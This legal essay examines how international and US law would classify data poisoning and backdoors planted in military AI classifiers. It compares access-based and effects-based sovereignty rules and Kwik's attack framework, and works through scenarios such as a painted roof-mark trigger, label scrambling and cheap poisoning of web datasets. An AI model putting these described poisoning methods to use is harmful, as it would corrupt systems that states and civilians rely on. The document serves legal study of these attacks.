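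The dispute over sovereignty therefore matters. Schmitt and Vihul (2017), in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, point out that operations seldom reach the thresholds for force or intervention, so most hostile ones raise only the question of sovereignty. Schmitt and Vihul, who directed and edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, were replying to Corn and another lawyer, Robert Taylor, who had denied that sovereignty is a separate rule. They cite judgments in which the International Court of Justice found a violation of sovereignty without finding force or intervention, including one from 1949 on British minesweeping in Albanian waters. Their reply is strong for physical trespass. If it also holds for computers, poisoning could be unlawful even when it is neither force nor coercion.

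### Covert action in US law

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should poison rivals' military AI and that US law already authorises this. Title 50 of the U.S. Code defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the government's role. Such action requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti also places poisoning under a category very close to pre-positioning, "preparation of the environment", which is the US military's term for secret work that creates favourable conditions for later operations.

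Even on Conti's account, American officials would still have to decide whether an operation collects information or changes something. As he describes it, the Defense Department's manual on intelligence activities lets intelligence units access or exploit foreign military technology, but making that technology fail seems to need the separate authority for covert action. A presidential finding also settles only whether American officials may act, so the country whose model they poison can still call the operation a breach of international law.

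Conti accepts that the law of war doesn't bind such operations in peacetime, but he wants planners to follow its main principles as policy. They should aim only at military systems, expect a concrete military advantage and weigh the risk to civilians. He warns that if a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States.

That risk would be hard to weigh in practice. Conti calls the goal "controlled degradation" and cautions planners not to promise that poisoning will ensure an error when it may only make one more likely. His caution is sensible because the effect of poison can depend on the clean data around it, and a planner usually doesn't know what else is in a foreign training set.

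### A breach at the point of entry

Kurosaki argues that the effects-based threshold gives a victim of poisoning very little protection until harm appears. Poisoning causes no physical damage. A defender of the threshold could say that a model with a backdoor has lost some of its function from the moment of poisoning. Kurosaki replies that nobody can demonstrate the loss until it shows, perhaps years later. To prove interference with a governmental function, the victim would have to trace a long chain of causes from the corrupted data to the harm. He thinks the British approach doesn't help either, because secretly changing training data doesn't take away a government's freedom to choose its policies.

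He concludes that the unauthorised access should count as the breach, so the victim would have a legal complaint as soon as somebody broke in, whatever they did to the data.

Kurosaki uses a military trial to show why the legal classification matters. In April 2023 the United Kingdom hosted a test in which British, American and Australian drones worked together and the three countries retrained AI models during the flight. If an adversary had slipped poisoned data into the shared system, the British government would have had no clear basis for calling this a violation of sovereignty, so it would have had no clear basis for countermeasures either. It could have pleaded necessity instead, but that requires a grave and imminent peril, which is hard to prove when the flaw is hidden.

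Under an access rule, copying the classifier's photographs and corrupting them are the same breach, so the line between collection and interference disappears. Kurosaki thinks AI justifies this, because stolen model weights are themselves a capability and can't be recalled, whereas the personnel records taken from the US government in 2015 revealed information about its capabilities. This is a good argument for taking theft more seriously, but it doesn't show that theft is as bad as sabotage, because the victim of a theft still has a working model. An access rule could allow for that difference in the victim's response, since countermeasures have to be proportionate to the injury.

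His evidence that poisoning is practical does not fit his rule well. He cites the $60 method of poisoning web datasets, which involves buying expired domain names and needs no unauthorised access to anyone's system.

### Poisoning before a war

In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore argues that poisoning only looks like classic sabotage. Contaminated fuel soon disables an armoured vehicle and harms few civilians. Poisoned data, however, may have no effect for years, and both military and civilian developers may train on it. White adds that once a model has learned from the data, the effects may be extremely difficult or impossible to remove completely.

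These differences are real, but some are matters of degree. White sees no solid historical precedent for the delay, yet Corn and Jensen recall that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software, which they say eventually led to a pipeline disaster. Shared data is a serious worry for a web dataset but much less so for a ministry's private collection of photographs. In experiments, later training on clean data has removed some effects but not others. An owner who finds the poisoned data can also delete it and retrain, which may be expensive for a large language model but should be quite cheap for a small classifier.

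White thinks the law of armed conflict can deal with poisoning once a war has started. But states will mostly carry out poisoning before a war, and that law doesn't apply retrospectively, even when the harm occurs during the war. Human rights law may restrict some operations against civilian systems, but it applies only to a limited extent outside a state's own territory.

He therefore turns to the Martens Clause, a principle in the law of armed conflict under which people keep some humanitarian protection in cases that treaties don't cover. He suggests it might also restrain states before a conflict. A government would then have to consider whether it could foresee harm to civilians, how essential the affected system was, and whether the damage was reversible. Under this approach, poisoning hospital data would be much harder to justify than poisoning the vehicle classifier.

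White acknowledges that the orthodox view limits the clause to armed conflict, while his argument needs it to apply outside armed conflict. He also concedes that even if states accepted a wider reading, it would give them no clear rules and wouldn't help with attribution or enforcement. For now, the clause is more useful as a reason for a government to restrain itself than as grounds for accusing another government.

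### Attacks during armed conflict

In the law of armed conflict, an "attack" is an act of violence against the adversary. An attack on a military target can be lawful, but the attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. If a weapon with a poisoned model fires on a civilian bus, its owner can blame the poisoner, and the poisoner can answer that the owner chose to use the weapon. Kwik (2024) tries to settle which of them has the attacker's duties in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*

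He covers both poisoning and adversarial examples, and divides them by the error that the adversary wants:

- Military false positive: the weapon fires on its owner's forces.
- Civilian false positive: the weapon fires on civilians, and the adversary wants it to.
- Agnostic false positive: the weapon wastes its fire on wrong targets, and the adversary doesn't care which.
- False negative: the weapon ignores the adversary's soldiers or vehicles.
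- Random drop: the weapon becomes less accurate in general.

Kwik counts the first two as attacks by the adversary because their purpose is violence. An agnostic false positive or a random drop is an attack only if the adversary could reasonably foresee the harm. He doesn't normally count a false negative, since it makes the weapon less violent, but notes that a broader reading would include one that seriously damaged the owner's military operations.

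In Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik invents an example in which an army hands out toy turtles in an occupied town. A pattern on the shells makes the enemy's automatic sentry guns misclassify the toys as rifles, and the guns kill dozens of villagers on their way home from the market. Although the army that handed out the turtles fired no shots, Kwik concludes that distributing them was itself an unlawful attack on civilians.

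Kwik's foreseeability test goes further than the Oslo Manual, a 2020 text by another group of experts. Under that manual, someone who intends to make an enemy weapon strike indiscriminately takes on the attacker's duties, but someone who merely foresees it does not. Kwik would give both people those duties, because the weapon's owner often can't detect the tampering in time to protect anyone. William Boothby, another lawyer in this field, compares some countermeasures to a parry in fencing, where someone who deflects a blow without choosing where it lands is not the attacker. Boothby treats the person's wishes as decisive, but Kwik usually gives more weight to what they could foresee.

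The test often excuses poisoning because the harm comes long after the poisoning. Suppose a poisoner makes a weapon more aggressive a month before its owner plans to use it. Kwik thinks the poisoner can't be expected to estimate civilian casualties without knowing where, or even whether, the owner will use it. The harm from general degradation is particularly hard to foresee. But if the poison makes a convoy's automatic guns less accurate only in towns, the poisoner has good reason to expect civilian deaths.

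Kwik considers backdoors the form of poisoning most likely to count as an attack, because the adversary controls when and how the error occurs. But the painted-roof example shows that control isn't enough. That backdoor makes the classifier label a military vehicle "civilian", which is a false negative and so probably not an attack. With perhaps the same number of photographs, the attacker could instead teach the classifier to label marked civilian vehicles "military", then paint the mark on buses so that a weapon would fire on them. That backdoor would be an unlawful attack on civilians.

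Causing a false negative can still break other rules. Perfidy means winning the enemy's trust by pretending to have protected status, with the intention of betraying that trust. Getting a classifier to label a tank "civilian" looks like perfidy, but Kwik prefers the view that only people can be deceived. On that view, there is no perfidy if an automatic weapon ignores the tank, but the accusation is more plausible if a soldier reads "civilian" on a screen and calls off a strike. Oddly, the person who painted the roof is therefore in more legal danger if the enemy keeps a human in control.

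A human in control also makes it harder to decide who attacked. In his later post, Kwik points out that a poisoned advice system harms people only through the operator who follows the advice. One then has to ask whether it was reasonable to follow the advice and whether the poisoner could foresee that the operator would. The same questions apply to a vehicle classifier that warns soldiers at a checkpoint.

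Kwik's framework is a proposal, and governments disagree about more basic points. The *Tallinn Manual* experts count a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, writes in Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that the test in the US military's manual is whether the operation's effects would count as a use of force if physical means had caused them. Articles of War's *CyCon 2026 Series* reports that experts at a 2026 conference were still debating which cyber operations are attacks.

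The owner of a poisoned weapon has duties regardless of who attacked it. Bobenrieth reports that a panel of experts thought states using AI to predict civilian harm must protect the AI's training data from poisoning. Kwik says owners must keep checking that their systems are reliable, but he doesn't hold them responsible for tampering they couldn't foresee or identify.

### Five versions of the vehicle classifier

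Suppose a defence ministry owns the vehicle classifier, and a foreign intelligence agency takes an interest in it during peacetime. None of these lawyers discusses this classifier, so the answers below are inferences from their positions.

In the simplest version, the agency breaks in remotely and copies the 100,000 photographs without changing anything. This is ordinary collection, which is a breach under an access-based threshold but normally not under an effects-based one. The answer would be much the same if the classifier belonged to a private company. CCDCOE notes that states disagree even about whether trade treaties protect a company's secrets from foreign spies.

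In another version, the agency breaks in and scrambles labels until the classifier becomes generally unreliable. This may not meet the effects-based threshold, even though it is interference in the ordinary sense. Schmitt and Vihul report that the *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that a loss of function counts if the victim needs a physical repair, such as new hard drives, but disagreed about lesser losses. The ministry's loss would be one of these, because it could repair the classifier by retraining it on correct labels. If its forces rely on the classifier, the ministry has a better argument, which a company that sorts old photographs for museums couldn't use. The experts listed "key national defence activities" among the governmental functions that sovereignty protects.

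If the agency scrambles only 500 labels, the classifier may hardly change. The government might then have no effect to complain about, even though a foreign state has altered its data.

The agency could instead plant the roof-mark backdoor. Hershkovitz describes this kind of dormant poisoning as a way for an adversary to put effects in place before it needs them. An access rule would treat the break-in itself as a breach, whereas under an effects rule the ministry would have to argue that the classifier is already impaired. Corn and Jensen would ask what the agency wanted. A backdoor that exists only to hide vehicles, and that the agency never mentions, is hard to describe as coercion. Coercion would be easier to argue if the agency revealed the backdoor and threatened to use it unless the ministry changed its policy.

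The agency might also poison the classifier to learn whether the ministry has a certain photograph of a secret site. This makes sense if the agency can submit photographs, perhaps through a contractor who accepts them from the public, but can't see other people's submissions. If it could read the whole training set, it could look for the photograph directly. Submitting photographs this way probably doesn't count as unauthorised access, though the ministry could say that it never gave permission for deliberately false labels.

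This version falls on both sides of the line because the agency alters data, but only to obtain information. Under PPD-20, the alteration might have counted as collection if it was essential to getting the intelligence. The *Tallinn Manual* experts judged the legality of spying by its method, and according to The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations*, they sometimes disagreed about particular methods. Since the classifier might misread little more than one photograph, this method would probably fall below their threshold for violating sovereignty.

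Finally, the agency could put mislabelled photographs on its own website and wait for the ministry's developers to collect them. It wouldn't have entered anyone's system, so an access rule wouldn't apply. An effects rule could apply in principle if the photographs eventually disrupted the country's defence, but the ministry would have to explain why the agency should answer for data that the ministry's own staff chose to download. The agency also couldn't control who else collected the photographs, and developers in its own country might do so.

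| What the agency does | Access-based threshold | Effects-based threshold | Corn and Jensen's test of coercion | Kwik's test, if the same thing happened in wartime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks in and copies the data | Breach | Normally no breach | Not coercive | Not an attack |
| Breaks in and degrades the classifier | Breach | Breach if it disrupts national defence, otherwise disputed | Coercive if meant to dictate policy | An attack if harm to people or property was foreseeable |
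| Breaks in and plants the roof-mark backdoor | Breach | Disputed while the backdoor is dormant | Depends on the purpose, but hard to show if secret | Probably not an attack, because it hides vehicles |
| Submits false labels to make the classifier leak records | Doubtful if the contractor accepts submissions from anyone | Probably no breach | Not coercive | Not an attack |
| Publishes bad images for others to collect | No breach | Possible breach, but causation is hard to prove | Depends on the purpose | Seldom an attack, because the harm is hard to foresee |

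Copying is the only version that clearly falls outside every test except the access rule, and the only one that involves no poisoning. The leak comes close to falling outside the same tests, so they treat poisoning to obtain information almost the same as ordinary spying. White's three considerations would also distinguish these versions by their risk to civilians, and would weigh most heavily against openly published images if civilian developers were likely to train on them.

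### Poisoning without a break-in

The access rule has a gap because poisoning may not require access to a protected system. Hershkovitz contrasts poisoning with classic cyber operations, which usually require such access, and says it may be enough to leave corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it. None of the recorded cases described earlier is known to have involved a break-in.

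Criminal lawyers face a similar problem with indirect prompt injection. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* explains that someone who hides instructions on their own web page might not exceed their authorised access under US computer-crime law, because the victim's AI agent has permission to read the page. Much the same may apply to a poisoner who publishes images for crawlers to collect.

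Supporters of an access rule could reply that this is the right result. A state may publish misleading pictures on its own website, and a foreign ministry that trains on them without checking is partly to blame. A ban would also have to distinguish poisoned images from ordinary propaganda, which states publish all the time. This could be difficult. The Pravda network's articles, for example, might be meant for readers, search engines, future training sets or all of them.

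They could also combine their rule with others. The African Union holds that unauthorised access is always unlawful, which doesn't imply that everything else is lawful. A state could object to any break-in and also to serious harm from data that someone published openly. This seems a better reply, but it brings back all the difficulties of proving an effect.

Insiders are another hard case. A contractor's employee who changes labels for a foreign agency has permission to edit them. If that permission doesn't cover sabotage, whether the access was authorised depends on the employee's purpose, which an access rule was supposed to make unnecessary to consider.

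### Proving a dormant backdoor

Kurosaki's objection to the effects rule is strongest for the roof mark, because the model would pass the ministry's ordinary tests. But he goes too far in claiming that nobody can demonstrate the impairment before it causes trouble. Once investigators know the trigger, they can add the mark to a test photograph and see whether the label changes.

Finding the trigger is the hard part, and the best scanners so far work on simple backdoors. But a break-in has to be found too. An access rule would have made Volt Typhoon's intrusions unlawful from the first day, but no victim could have used the rule before discovering the intrusion. Which rule helps the ministry sooner therefore depends on whether it first finds the problem in its server logs or in its tests of the classifier.

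States that favour an effects rule could accept that a dormant backdoor is already a loss of function, because the classifier is supposed to recognise military vehicles with or without paint on the roof and no longer does. This reading is reasonable, but it could be awkward for some of these states. If a hidden flaw counts before it does any harm, opponents could argue that the malware those states have left in foreign power grids counts too.

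### Evidence of intent

Tests that depend on intent are easier to apply before an operation than after it, because lawyers reviewing a plan can ask what it is for, while a ministry that discovers a backdoor has no one to ask. Corn and Jensen imagine lawyers advising the US government about its own plans. Kwik similarly says he wrote his framework mainly for a commander acting in good faith who wants to know which duties apply.

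Kwik admits that intent is hard to prove and that the evidence may be secret. He replies that courts often infer a person's state of mind from their actions, and investigators could similarly infer it from the technical design. A backdoor gives its maker so much control that the maker almost certainly wanted the result. He adds that owners should keep good records, since they may be the only people able to work out what happened.

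This works quite well if the records show that somebody added 500 photographs with the same painted mark and false label. Without such records, the inference is much weaker, because triggers and harmful behaviour can also arise by accident.

Even with good evidence that someone planted the backdoor on purpose, the ministry may not be able to tell what it was for. The roof mark could hide tanks during an invasion or get a lorry full of listening equipment past a checkpoint in peacetime. The agency would be preparing for war in the first case and for more spying in the second, but the ministry would find the same 500 photographs in its training set either way.
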